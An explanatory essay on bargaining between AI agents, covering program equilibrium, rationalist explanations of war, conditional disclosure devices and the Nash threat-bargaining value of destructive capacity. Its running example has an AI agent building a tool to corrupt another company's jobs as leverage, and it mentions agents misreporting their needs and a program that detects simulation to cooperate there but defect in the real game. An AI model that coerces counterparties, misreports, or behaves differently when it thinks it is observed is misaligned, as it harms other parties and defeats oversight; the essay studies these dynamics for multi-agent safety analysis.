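# Mutual transparency between AI agents and the bargaining value of destructive capacity

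## Bargaining, threats and what can be inspected

Mutual transparency between AI agents means that each agent can verify facts about the other, such as what it can do or how it will respond to an offer, before they deal with one another. Game theorists, economists and political scientists have studied for decades how hidden facts undermine agreements and how the power to hurt an opponent shapes the terms of a settlement. Software agents connect the two subjects because one program can read another's code.

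Suppose two companies share a computing cluster, and each leaves an AI agent to negotiate for its processor time. Tonight the agents have 100 processor hours to divide. If they agree on a split, the cluster runs at full load. If they have not agreed by midnight, each company gets 30 hours by default and the other 40 go to waste. Each agent also has enough access to the shared machines that it could, with some work, build a tool for corrupting the other's jobs. The case is invented but not far-fetched. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, lists hacking a system to limit its resources as one form coercion might take.

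Parties bargain when they would all gain from some agreement but differ over which one. The payoffs they get if bargaining fails are called the disagreement point, which here is 30 hours for each company. Agreement adds 40 hours to their combined total. A simple rule of thumb, the split-the-surplus rule, gives each side its disagreement payoff plus half of what agreement adds, so each company ends up with 50 hours.

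Threat capacity is the ability to impose losses on another party if no deal is reached. Arming means spending resources to acquire that ability, or the ability to win a fight. Threat capacity includes more than weapons, such as the corrupting tool or a file of embarrassing documents. Suppose the first agent builds the tool and would run it if the talks failed, which cuts the second company's no-deal payoff from 30 hours to 10. Agreement now adds 60 hours, and the same rule gives the first company 60 and the second 40. The first company gains ten hours even though the tool never runs, so the tool was worth building if it took less than ten hours' worth of resources. If the second agent builds one too, the disagreement point drops to 10 hours each, the split returns to 50–50, and both companies have spent resources for no gain.

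That arithmetic applies when both agents know the numbers. Private information is something relevant to the deal that only one party knows, such as the existence of the tool. If an agent that has never heard of the tool holds out for 50 hours while the tool's owner holds out for 60, they will reach midnight without a deal. Hammond and colleagues describe the general mechanism. An agent that is unsure about its counterpart has to weigh better terms against the risk of a refusal, and sometimes the other side refuses. They add that the problem comes from incentives rather than a lack of skill, so more capable AI may not fix it by default.

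Announcing the tool does not help much either, since an agent without one could make the same announcement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that misreports its priority or need when competing for a shared resource. Game theorists call statements like these, which take no effort to make and can't be checked, cheap talk. The alternative is verifiable disclosure, which reveals a fact in a way that nobody can fake. For example, the first agent might corrupt a worthless test job while the second watches.

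Nash set this difficulty aside at the start of formal bargaining theory. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) assumes two highly rational individuals, each with "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the treatment to situations in which threats play a role.

### Four things an inspector might verify

The second agent in the cluster might want to know whether the corrupting tool exists. This is a fact about what the first agent can do now, and someone with access to that agent's files could in principle check it. The parties have capability transparency when each can verify what the other is able to do.

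An agent that inspects another agent's files can see which tools it has now, but not whether it will decide to build a new or better one next week. The inspecting agent might be more worried about that future decision. Hammond and colleagues recall the hypothesis that German fear of Russia's rising power did much to cause the First World War, and that a credible Russian commitment not to expand its influence might have prevented it. Counting Russia's army in 1914 would not have shown Germany how large it would become.

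Decision transparency means that each party can verify how the other will choose, for example by reading its source code. This would let the other agent check whether the first would really run the tool if the talks failed and hold back if they succeeded. Knowing what an agent is capable of is not enough to predict this. In a ransomware attack, the victim knows that the hacker can lock up data but cannot see whether paying will bring it back. Hammond and colleagues note that the extortion works better when the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the data.

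The last item is what the agent wants, which in the cluster is how badly its company needs the hours. Nash assumed this was known, but it is the item an agent bidding for a shared resource has most reason to exaggerate.

Arguments about transparency often conflate its different uses. Hammond and colleagues cite the same work, on programs that read each other's code, both as a way to overcome private information and as a way to make commitments, which are separate problems. Reading the code that governs how an agent responds to offers may not reveal what tools are on its disk, and auditing the disk doesn't show whether the agent would use them.

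If the second agent can verify only that the tool exists, it cannot tell whether its disagreement payoff is 10 hours or still 30. If it can also read the first agent's procedure and finds a rule never to run the tool, the tool gives the first agent no bargaining advantage. A rule to run it whenever talks fail has the opposite effect. An agent that can detect a tool before it is finished may also have time to respond. Much of the disagreement over whether transparency encourages arming depends on which of these facts the parties can see.

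### Programs that read each other

The standard model of decision transparency is the program game, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's program before acting. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, introduced it with a problem not unlike the cluster. Two programmers must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both open it than if neither does, but each does best by keeping its own space closed while the other's is open. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and with one common choice of numbers it looks like this (the first player's payoff comes first):

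| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the ordinary game, where players simply choose an action, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and get 1.

Tennenholtz's solution rests on John von Neumann's idea that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the texts no longer match, so the unchanged program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. A set of programs like this, where no player can gain by submitting a different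 one, is called a program equilibrium. The program in this example predates that term; McAfee published it in 1984 and Howard in 1988, according to Oesterheld (2022), *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.

The players may not reach this equilibrium, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium with each other, even when each can read the other's code. Small differences can also break the cooperative pair. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program games at Carnegie Mellon University, told Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that an extra space in one of the programs would be enough, as would writing "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". Two teams that had the same idea independently would almost certainly end up defecting. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues,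 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

They proposed reasoning about what the other program does instead of how its code is written. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot's code would make it cooperate if there were a proof of P, so the system can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. It can therefore prove P, and both searches succeed.

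Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that the result still holds when the programs search only proofs up to a fixed length. This is unintuitive. Of about 100 computer science students and faculty they asked, about 95% guessed that the search would end without finding a proof and the programs would defect. They also tried the reverse default, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. By the same logic, two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it sounds friendlier. Programs that can fully inspect each other's procedures can therefore settle into mutual defection as firmly as into mutual cooperation.

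A simulation-based program runs its opponent instead of proving things about it. If two such programs simply run each other, neither finishes, because each simulation starts another. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed this by having the program cooperate outright with some small probability ε, and otherwise simulate how the opponent plays against it and copy that move. When two of these programs meet, one of the nested simulations cooperates outright after roughly 1/ε steps on average, and each program above it then copies that cooperation. With the payoffs in the table, a player who always defects against this program gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε. That is less than the 3 from cooperating as long as ε is below two-thirds.

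Oesterheld later proved in a note that the proof-based and simulation-based programs also cooperate with one another if ε is small enough, while the exact-copy program defects against all of them. Simulation looks more practical for AI agents. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas a program that simulates its opponent only has to run it.

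Oesterheld thinks the model could be quite literal. For example, a charity that uses an AI system to allocate its donations could publish the code. His counter-example is trading firms, because their dealings are close to zero-sum and they don't want to show competitors how their bots work. Critch and colleagues extend the idea to institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested language models in program games.

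In most real cases, though, an agent would see only part of the other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief might come from querying a deployed model without seeing its weights, or from knowing only that both agents belong to the same model family. If the belief identifies the exact program, the result is an ordinary program game, and if it carries no information, the players face the original dilemma. In the paper's experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency raised both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium can sustain and the amount that emerged when programs with higher payoffs spread through a population. These results are encouraging for transparency, but they are limited because players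 in the Prisoner's Dilemma have no option to acquire destructive capacity.

### How much an equilibrium allows

Tennenholtz's second theorem applies to any game with finitely many strategies, and it needs one more definition. A player's minimax payoff is the worst payoff the others can hold that player to when it responds as well as it can. In symbols, with $u_i$ for player i's payoff, $s_i$ for its strategy and $s_{-i}$ for everyone else's:

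$$v_i = \min_{s_{-i}} \max_{s_i} u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$$

According to the theorem, a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it is feasible (some combination of strategies produces it) and gives every player at least its minimax payoff. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after a family of similar results about repeated games.

The proof generalises the exact-copy program. For any outcome that meets the two conditions, every player submits the same text. It contains the strategies for that outcome and, for each player, the strategies the others can use to hold that player to its minimax payoff. If all the texts match, the programs play the chosen outcome. If one player's text differs, the others' programs hold that player to its minimax payoff, so it gains nothing by switching. In a repeated game the punishment would come in later rounds, but here the programs can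 punish in the same round because they read each other's code.

This permits a wide range of outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above the minimax payoff is 1, so mutual cooperation qualifies, but so does an arrangement that Oesterheld described to Filan, in which one player always cooperates and the other does so only 60% of the time. The first player averages 1.8 and the second 3.4. The first player has no incentive to deviate because the other's program would respond to any change by defecting, which would leave the first player with at most 1. Cooper and colleagues proved that simulation-based programs cannot reach quite the whole range of outcomes unless they share a source of random numbers.

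Tennenholtz calls the minimax payoff the "threat point", which is easily confused with the disagreement point. The minimax payoff is the most an agent can get if the others do all they can to hold it down, even if they harm themselves by doing so. The disagreement point is what the agents get when talks fail. Once the first agent in the cluster has its tool, the second company's minimax payoff is 10 hours, even if the first agent would never run the tool and the disagreement point is still 30. By the folk theorem's standard, a 90–10 split is then a possible equilibrium, whereas before the tool existed the second company could not have got less than 30. Arming widens the set of possible outcomes, but agents that read each other's code may not agree to the lopsided ones.

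The model also assumes that players know each other's payoffs and available actions from the start, so inspection reveals only the procedure each player uses to choose an action. It has no earlier stage in which a player could invest in a new way of doing harm. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) relaxes the assumption of shared knowledge by using programs that disclose private information conditionally. But a theorem about fixed capabilities cannot show whether players would want to acquire more of them.

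Does inspection prevent breakdown between the two agents in the cluster, so that they stop wasting the 40 hours? And how does it change the return on building the corrupting tool, once an agent that has the tool can prove it?

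## The view that inspection prevents breakdown

Fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, and both know this in advance. They could agree to the division they expect from a war and avoid the destruction. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to do this. The same question applies to the two agents in the cluster, and Fearon's answer is the basis of the strongest argument for letting them inspect each other.

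Fearon imagines two people dividing $100. They can agree on a split or fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. In general, if side A wins with probability $p$ and fighting costs the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$ (as fractions of the prize), both prefer a deal whenever A's share lies between $p - c_A$ and $p + c_B$. Such a range always exists if fighting is costly, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the sides can divide the prize. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because the parties can usually add a side payment or take turns.

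The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. If both people in the example feel certain of winning, each values fighting at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. Fearon accepts the arithmetic but asks how rational leaders could disagree. With the same information they should reach the same estimate, so at least one of them must know something that the other doesn't. If they pooled what they knew, they would find the bargaining range again.

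Rival states often don't reveal how strong or determined they are, because each wants good terms as well as peace. A weak side gains by claiming to be strong, and its opponent knows this. In Fearon's model, the opponent therefore makes the same demand whatever it hears, if lying carries no penalty. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but three days earlier the German foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Mobilising troops is more convincing than talking because it carries a real risk of war, which a less determined state might not dare to take.

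Sometimes a side would rather hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. Russia refused to compromise because it expected Japan to back down. The Japanese could not just announce that their army was good, because the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning less likely.

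Fearon's other main explanation does not depend on hidden information. Suppose two sides divide a prize worth 1 every year, and each discounts the future by a tenth a year, so the whole stream is worth 10. The winner of a war would take the prize for good, and each side would lose 1 by fighting. Side 1 would win with probability 0.3 this year, but 0.7 in any later year. From next year, then, side 1 can demand 0.8 of the prize, because side 2 would do no better by fighting. Even if side 1 gave up all of this year's prize, side 2 could expect only 2.8 in total from peace, compared with 6 from attacking now. So side 2 launches a preventive attack, meaning one intended to stop the other side from becoming stronger. Both sides would do better than war if side 1 promised to keep taking only 0.3 a year and kept the promise, but next year side 1 would gain by breaking it.

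Capability transparency does not solve this problem, because both sides already know how their strength will shift. Decision transparency might, because the promise would be credible if side 2 could read the program that will make next year's demand and be sure that side 1 would not replace it. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute in London, suggests that two advanced AI systems could go further and build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

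### A war that verification removes

The case for inspection is clearest when hidden strength is the only obstacle to agreement. Suppose two sides are dividing a prize worth 1. Side 1 makes a single offer, and they fight if side 2 refuses. Fighting costs each side 0.1. Side 2 wins with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. It therefore expects 0.2 or 0.6 from fighting, and accepts any offer at least that good. Side 2 knows its own strength, but side 1 knows only that side 2 is strong with probability 1/4.

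Side 1 has two sensible offers. It can offer 0.6, which side 2 always accepts, or offer 0.2 and fight if side 2 turns out to be strong. These are its payoffs, along with what it would get if it could verify side 2's strength first:

| | Side 2 weak (3/4) | Side 2 strong (1/4) | Side 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offer 0.6** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| **Offer 0.2** | 0.8 | 0.2 (war) | 0.65 |
| **Verify, then offer** | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 |

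Without verification, side 1 does best to offer 0.2, and war follows a quarter of the time. Nobody has made a mistake. Side 1 is running a calculated risk, which Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, call the risk-return trade-off. By their formula, side 1 takes the gamble whenever the probability that side 2 is strong is below

$$\frac{0.7 - 0.3}{(0.7 - 0.3) + 0.1 + 0.1} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

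With verification, side 1 offers 0.2 to a weak opponent and 0.6 to a strong one, and they never fight. Without it, they would fight a quarter of the time and together lose 0.2 in each war, so verification saves 0.05 on average. Side 1 gets all of that gain because it makes the only offer and gives side 2 the least it will accept.

Verification prevents war only if side 1 would otherwise have risked a low offer. If side 2 had been strong with probability 3/4, side 1 would have offered 0.6 whether side 2 was weak or strong, and there would have been no war even without verification. Verification would then only have cut a weak side 2's share from 0.6 to 0.2.

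Fey and Ramsay, among others, objected in 2007 that the war in such models comes from an artificial rule. The game ends once side 2 refuses 0.2, even though side 1 then knows that side 2 is strong and would like to offer 0.6. Slantchev and Tarar reply to their broader complaint, that one side can start a war alone, by pointing out that either side could have guaranteed peace. Side 1 could have offered slightly more than 0.6, and side 2 could have accepted whatever it got. Adding a second offer wouldn't necessarily fix the problem, because if side 2 expected a better offer to follow, it would refuse the first even when weak, and a refusal would no longer prove strength.

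In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, in trade, a better procedure often cannot replace verification. Suppose a buyer and a seller each privately know what an item is worth to them, and their possible valuations overlap. Then no procedure that both would join voluntarily, and that needs no outside subsidy, completes every worthwhile trade.

The war example has the same problem. If the sides never fight, a weak side 2 can get whatever a strong one gets by claiming to be strong, so both types of side 2 must receive the same share on average. A strong side 2 won't take less than 0.6, which leaves side 1 with at most 0.4. But side 1 would average 0.5 by fighting every time. So no procedure that relies on side 2's word can rule out war and still be worth joining for both sides.

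### When silence gives the answer away

Inspection can work even when it is voluntary. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied sellers who can prove how good their product is but don't have to. Suppose used cars are worth $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000 with equal probability, and each seller has a mechanic's report that nobody can fake. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, $2,000, so the seller of a $3,000 car would show the report. The average among the silent sellers would then be $1,500, so the seller of a $2,000 car would show the report too. Buyers would therefore assume that any seller who stays silent has a $1,000 car. This process, in which sellers disclose because buyers treat silence as bad news, is called unraveling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) states more generally that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be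 unfavourable to his product.

In the war example, unraveling takes one step. A strong side 2 proves its strength, side 1 infers that a silent side 2 is weak, and they avoid the war without either side being forced to disclose anything. But a strong side 2 gets 0.6 from either the deal or the war, so it is indifferent to disclosing. Under the split-the-surplus rule, it would get 0.7 from a deal and would prefer to disclose.

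*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies games in which a party may not want the other side to know everything about it, because the other side would then leave it with no more than its outside option. The paper finds that many outcomes are possible in these games, and that in some of them the party with evidence to disclose ends up worse off than if it could not disclose it.

Unraveling also fails when a party might be silent because it has nothing to disclose. If some car sellers never had a report, the owner of a bad car can pass as one of them. Unraveling can fail when disclosure costs money, since a seller whose car is only slightly better than average may not find it worth paying. DiGiovanni and Clifton focus on a different obstacle. Even when everyone is known to be able to disclose for free, the evidence that would prove a party's strength may also reveal something it needs to hide.

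### Inspectors who learn too much

Their example adds one detail to the war above. Country 2 has a weak point in one of two places, and country 1 thinks each equally likely. Country 1 can make a sneak attack on either place, whether or not the countries also go to war. It would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it won't attack without knowing where the weak point is. But inspectors who assess country 2's army will also discover its location.

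Suppose a successful sneak attack would gain 0.05 for country 1 and take 0.1 from country 2, while a failed one would lose country 1 0.08. If a strong country 2 lets the inspectors in, it is offered 0.6 and then attacked, which leaves it with 0.5. If it keeps them out and fights, it gets 0.6. So it keeps them out, even if country 1 takes this as a sign of weakness. Because strong countries also refuse inspection, country 1 can no longer be sure that a country that refuses is weak, and the war still happens a quarter of the time. Country 1 would like to promise not to use what it learns, but once it knows the location, it does better by attacking.

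The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the same paper, cites a condition that helps explain the failure. A player's type is everything it privately knows, and full unraveling is certain if there is no circle of types in which each would rather be mistaken for the next. Such a circle exists here, because a country whose weak point is in the north would like its enemy to think it was in the south, and vice versa.

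If country 2 could prove its strength without giving away the location, ordinary disclosure would be enough. The paper suggests that this kind of selective proof may be hard for AI agents. An agent may only be able to prove something about itself by sharing its source code or all the parameters of a neural network. If the network has no cleanly separated parts, the recipient may find something to exploit.

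### Disclosing only to a matching device

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional on how the other side will use it. Each player submits a device that determines the player's action and which other players learn the player's type, and both can depend on the other players' devices. Country 2's device can therefore admit the inspectors only if country 1's device will leave the weak point alone and make a fair offer, such as 0.7 to a strong country 2 and 0.3 to a weak one. Each country then gets 0.1 more than it would from fighting, whether country 2 is strong or weak.

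Such conditions are circular when stated loosely, though, because if each device discloses only when the other does, each decision depends on the other. The basic construction avoids this by having each device check the other's identity rather than its behavior, much like Tennenholtz's exact-copy program. If all the devices belong to the agreed set, they disclose their types to one another and play the agreed actions. If one player submits a device outside the set, the others punish that player and disclose nothing to it.

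This leads to a folk theorem for games with private information. As in Tennenholtz's version, one condition is that the payoffs are feasible, though the plan that produces them can now depend on everyone's types and on a random signal that all the players see. The other condition replaces the minimax payoff with a version for players who know their own type but not anyone else's. For each player $j$ the others must have a punishment policy $\tau_{-j}$ such that, for every type $t_j$ that $j$ might have,

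$$x_j(t_j) \geq \max_{a_j} \mathbb{E}\left[u_j\big(t, (a_j, \tau_{-j}(\cdot \mid t_{-j}))\big)\right].$$

The left-hand side is what player $j$ gets from the agreement. The right-hand side is the most it can expect from any action $a_j$ while the others punish it, averaged over the types $t_{-j}$ they might have. DiGiovanni and Clifton call payoffs that meet this condition interim individually rational. They prove that a set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium exactly when it meets both conditions.

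The proof also shows why the devices share information selectively. The punishers may need to know one another's types to coordinate, so they disclose them among themselves. They hide their types from the player they are punishing, who could use that knowledge to defend itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that the devices Peters and Szentes proposed in 2012 always disclose, even to the player being punished, and that the range of equilibrium payoffs is smaller as a result.

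Their theorem also drops the condition that payoffs be incentive compatible, i.e. that no player would do better by lying about its type. Françoise Forges required this condition in her 2013 folk theorem for players who can make conditional commitments but cannot verify each other's types. The fair offers above do not meet it, since a weak country 2 would rather have 0.7 than 0.3 and would claim to be strong. With verifiable disclosure, country 2 cannot lie. Its device can only reveal that it is weak or reveal nothing, and if it reveals nothing, country 1's device punishes country 2. The theorem thus avoids the obstacle that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified, because they assumed that people can misreport what they know, which DiGiovanni and Clifton rule out by assumption.

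The same approach can help when there is no weak point to protect. The earlier version of the paper considers two firms bidding for a good in an auction where both must pay their bids, win or lose. Each firm privately knows the good's value to it, a number $s$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its value and each bids $s^2/2$. If the values are 0.8 and 0.6, they bid 0.32 and 0.18, spending a total of 0.5 competing for a good worth at most 0.8. With conditional disclosure, they could compare values first. The firm with the higher value would then bid a token amount and the other would bid nothing. This requires verification, because otherwise the firm with the lower value would exaggerate it.

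### A program that discloses conditionally

Devices that recognise only an agreed set of other devices are as fragile as the exact-copy program, so DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote a program that judges other programs by what they do. It extends Oesterheld's simulation-based program, with cooperation defined as disclosing one's type and playing the agreed action.

To choose its action, the program first simulates the others to see whether they will disclose their types to it. It punishes if any of them won't. Otherwise, it usually simulates their actions too, and cooperates only if they would cooperate. To decide whether to disclose, it checks that the other player would disclose in return and would either cooperate or join in punishing someone else. In both cases, it has a small chance, set by ε, of skipping the simulations and just cooperating or disclosing, so the chain of simulations doesn't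 go on forever.

The chain is harder to stop than in Oesterheld's version. Each program has to simulate both the disclosures and the actions of the others, so the number of simulations multiplies at every level. If each copy stopped independently, some branches might never end. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the programs a shared random signal that makes all the copies at a given level stop together. They also prevent each program from detecting which level it is on, because a program that detected it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

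If everyone uses the program, they all disclose and play the agreed actions with certainty. A player who switches to another program may gain slightly from the occasions when the others cooperate without checking. If $\bar{u}$ is the largest payoff in the game, the gain is at most

$$\delta = \bar{u}\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right),$$

or about 2% of $\bar{u}$ when ε is 0.01. The program also sometimes punishes another that would have cooperated, because it has to cut some simulations short.

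If an agent shares its code, the other agent might read the private information straight out of it and disclose nothing in return, before any conditions on disclosure can take effect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code for an agent's strategy from the code that holds its secrets. Alternatively, each agent could place a copy of itself in a sealed box. The copies would inspect each other in full and report only what the devices had agreed to disclose, and the box would delete its contents if either tried to send out more. Neither idea explains how an agent can show that the code it has shared is the code that actually controls it, a more basic problem that the paper acknowledges.

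### What the theorem assumes

The result depends on several assumptions. Inspection is reliable, so players cannot disclose a false type. They submit their devices simultaneously, so nobody can lock in a demand first and leave the other to adapt. They share a common prior, so before any disclosure both countries agree that country 2 is strong with probability 1/4. They can all observe a common source of randomness. Finally, each device can determine what the others are committed to. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no human institution or AI system met these requirements when they wrote, and present the result as an ideal standard. They worry in particular that agents trained by different developers may not be able to understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate.

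Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem proves only that efficient equilibria exist, not that agents will reach them. Duclaux and colleagues show, for games without private information, that any equilibrium in which players simply choose fixed actions remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency. The same reasoning applies to the two countries. If country 2's device never admits inspectors and country 1's device always offers 0.2, neither country gains by making its own device more sophisticated, because the other device won't respond. They can go on fighting a quarter of the time even though they have the means to avoid it.

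The countries may also disagree about which peaceful outcome to aim for. Country 1 averaged 0.65 when it gambled on the low offer, but it averages only 0.6 under the fair offers of 0.7 and 0.3, even though they avoid war. The theorem allows this because country 2 can use its device to threaten to reject every offer, which would leave country 1 with 0.5. Country 1 would prefer an agreement that gave country 2 0.6 or 0.2, because its own average would then be 0.7. Both agreements are efficient, but if each country submits a device that accepts only the agreement that country prefers, the devices don't match and the countries may end up fighting.

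These results still strongly support the view that inspection can prevent breakdown between parties whose strength is fixed. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, chance determines each player's type before the game begins, and country 2 is strong with probability 1/4 whether or not anyone can inspect it. But under either agreement, a strong country 2 gets 0.4 more than a weak one. If country 2 could choose to become strong, that difference would give it a reason to arm, and the probability would no longer be fixed at 1/4.

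## The view that provable destructive capacity buys better terms

In Nash's 1953 model, each party chooses what it will do to the other if the talks fail. The parties compete over the disagreement point first and negotiate afterwards. The argument that transparency encourages arming starts from this model.

Nash's earlier theory took the disagreement point as given. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) lists the four conditions he placed on a settlement. It should waste no available gains and treat identically placed parties alike. It should not depend on the units in which each party measures its payoff, or change when the parties lose options they would not have chosen anyway. The only settlement that meets all four conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. If the parties can transfer payoffs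 freely, as with money or processor hours, that product is largest when the gains are equal, which gives the split-the-surplus rule.

The 1953 model adds a stage at the beginning, in which each party commits to a threat. If the two threats would leave the parties with $d_1$ and $d_2$, and cooperation is worth $s$ in total, party 1 ends up with

$$d_1 + \frac{s - d_1 - d_2}{2} = \frac{s}{2} + \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}.$$

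Only the difference between $d_1$ and $d_2$ affects the division. A threat that would take three units from party 1 and five from party 2 is therefore worth making for party 1, because it shifts the difference by two in party 1's favour and increases party 1's share by one unit.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give an example in which party 1 chooses the row and party 2 the column:

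| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the parties simply play this game, party 1 chooses Up, party 2 chooses Left, and they get 1 and 5. In Nash's model, party 1 threatens Down, which would leave both with nothing. The difference between their payoffs under the threat is then zero and the best total is 6, so each party gets 3. In effect, party 2 gives party 1 two units not to play Down. Kohlberg and Neyman then change the game so that party 1 loses a unit if it plays Down against Left. With this change, party 1 gets 2.5 and party 2 gets 3.5.

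If the talks failed, though, party 1 would rather play Up and get at least 1. Party 2 has no reason to pay unless something binds party 1 to a choice it would regret. Nash assumed that the parties are bound by their threats. Harsanyi explains in the 1994 seminar that players in a cooperative game, in Nash's sense, can make "irrevocable threats" as well as enforceable agreements. Nash also assumed that each party sees the other's threat. In a passage that Duman and Trockel (2020) quote in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, he writes that the parties make their second move "with full information about what was done in the first move".

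People have few reliable ways to bind themselves like this, though anger may be one. *Credible Threats* (2025) models a player who would normally rather share than punish, but who becomes aggressive when the other player does something unexpected and frustrating. If he threatens to punish a move and believes the other player took him seriously, he no longer expects that move. If the other player then makes it anyway, he becomes angry enough to carry out the threat.

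An AI agent could use a program to make the irrevocable threat that Nash assumed. Party 1 has made such a threat if its code plays Down whenever there is no deal, party 2 can read the code, and nobody can replace the code after the talks fail. Decision transparency thus lets agents commit to threats, just as it let Tennenholtz's programs commit to cooperating.

### Half a unit for each unit of harm

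The same rule puts a price on destructive capacity. Suppose two sides can share a surplus $S$ if they agree and get nothing if they don't. Side 1 can also inflict a loss of $h_1$ on side 2, side 2 can inflict $h_2$ on side 1, and each has visibly committed to doing so if the talks fail. The disagreement payoffs are then $-h_2$ for side 1 and $-h_1$ for side 2. Agreement adds $S + h_1 + h_2$ to their combined total, so side 1 gets

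$$-h_2 + \frac{S + h_1 + h_2}{2} = \frac{S + h_1 - h_2}{2}.$$

A side gains half a unit from the other side for each unit of harm it can verifiably inflict. The corrupting tool in the cluster could destroy 20 of the second company's hours, so the first company gained 10 hours from the second.

Kohlberg and Neyman get the same result in a business example. One firm is developing a product and another an add-on, which works only if both firms choose the same technology. The add-on would earn its maker 2 on average. The first firm's own profit doesn't depend on the choice, but it could cut the other's expected profit to 1 by picking its technology at random. The threat of this loss of 1 earns the first firm a payment of 0.5.

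To see whether capacity is worth buying, let $S$ be 100 and let a capacity of $h$ cost $h^2/40$, so that each further unit costs more than the last. Side 1 keeps building until the next unit costs as much as it earns:

$$\frac{h}{20} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{so } h = 10.$$

This costs 2.5. Side 2 faces the same problem and makes the same choice. These are the payoffs after paying for any arms:

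| | Side 2 does not arm | Side 2 arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Side 1 does not arm** | 50, 50 | 45, 52.5 |
| **Side 1 arms** | 52.5, 45 | 47.5, 47.5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with arming in the place of defecting. As in the cluster, the two threats cancel out.

The size of the surplus doesn't affect how much each side arms. With 1,000 to divide instead of 100, each would still build a capacity of 10, because another unit of harm would still move half a unit of the surplus.

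The calculation assumes that side 2 can verify both the capacity and the commitment to use it. Suppose side 2 can verify the capacity but thinks there is only a 20% chance that side 1 would use it. Each unit of capacity then earns side 1 a tenth of a unit, so side 1 builds only 2, for a net gain of 0.1. If side 2 can also read a rule in side 1's code that requires it to use the capacity whenever talks fail, side 1 builds 10, for a net gain of 2.5. The rule would be worth nothing if side 2 could not tell whether side 1 had any capacity. Capability transparency and decision transparency therefore each make the other more valuable to an agent that wants to threaten.

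### Hiding the capacity

Now suppose that neither side can see what the other has built. The deal can depend only on what each side believes. If side 2 believes that side 1 has a capacity of $b$, side 1's payoff is

$$\frac{S + b - h_2}{2} - \frac{h_1^2}{40}.$$

If side 1 builds in secret, $h_1$ rises but $b$ does not change, so side 1 spends resources on capacity that does not improve its terms. Refusing the deal and using the capacity would not help either, because hurting side 2 does not benefit side 1. Side 1 therefore builds nothing, and side 2, which can work this out, sets $b$ at zero. The same reasoning applies with the sides reversed, so neither builds and each gets 50 instead of 47.5.

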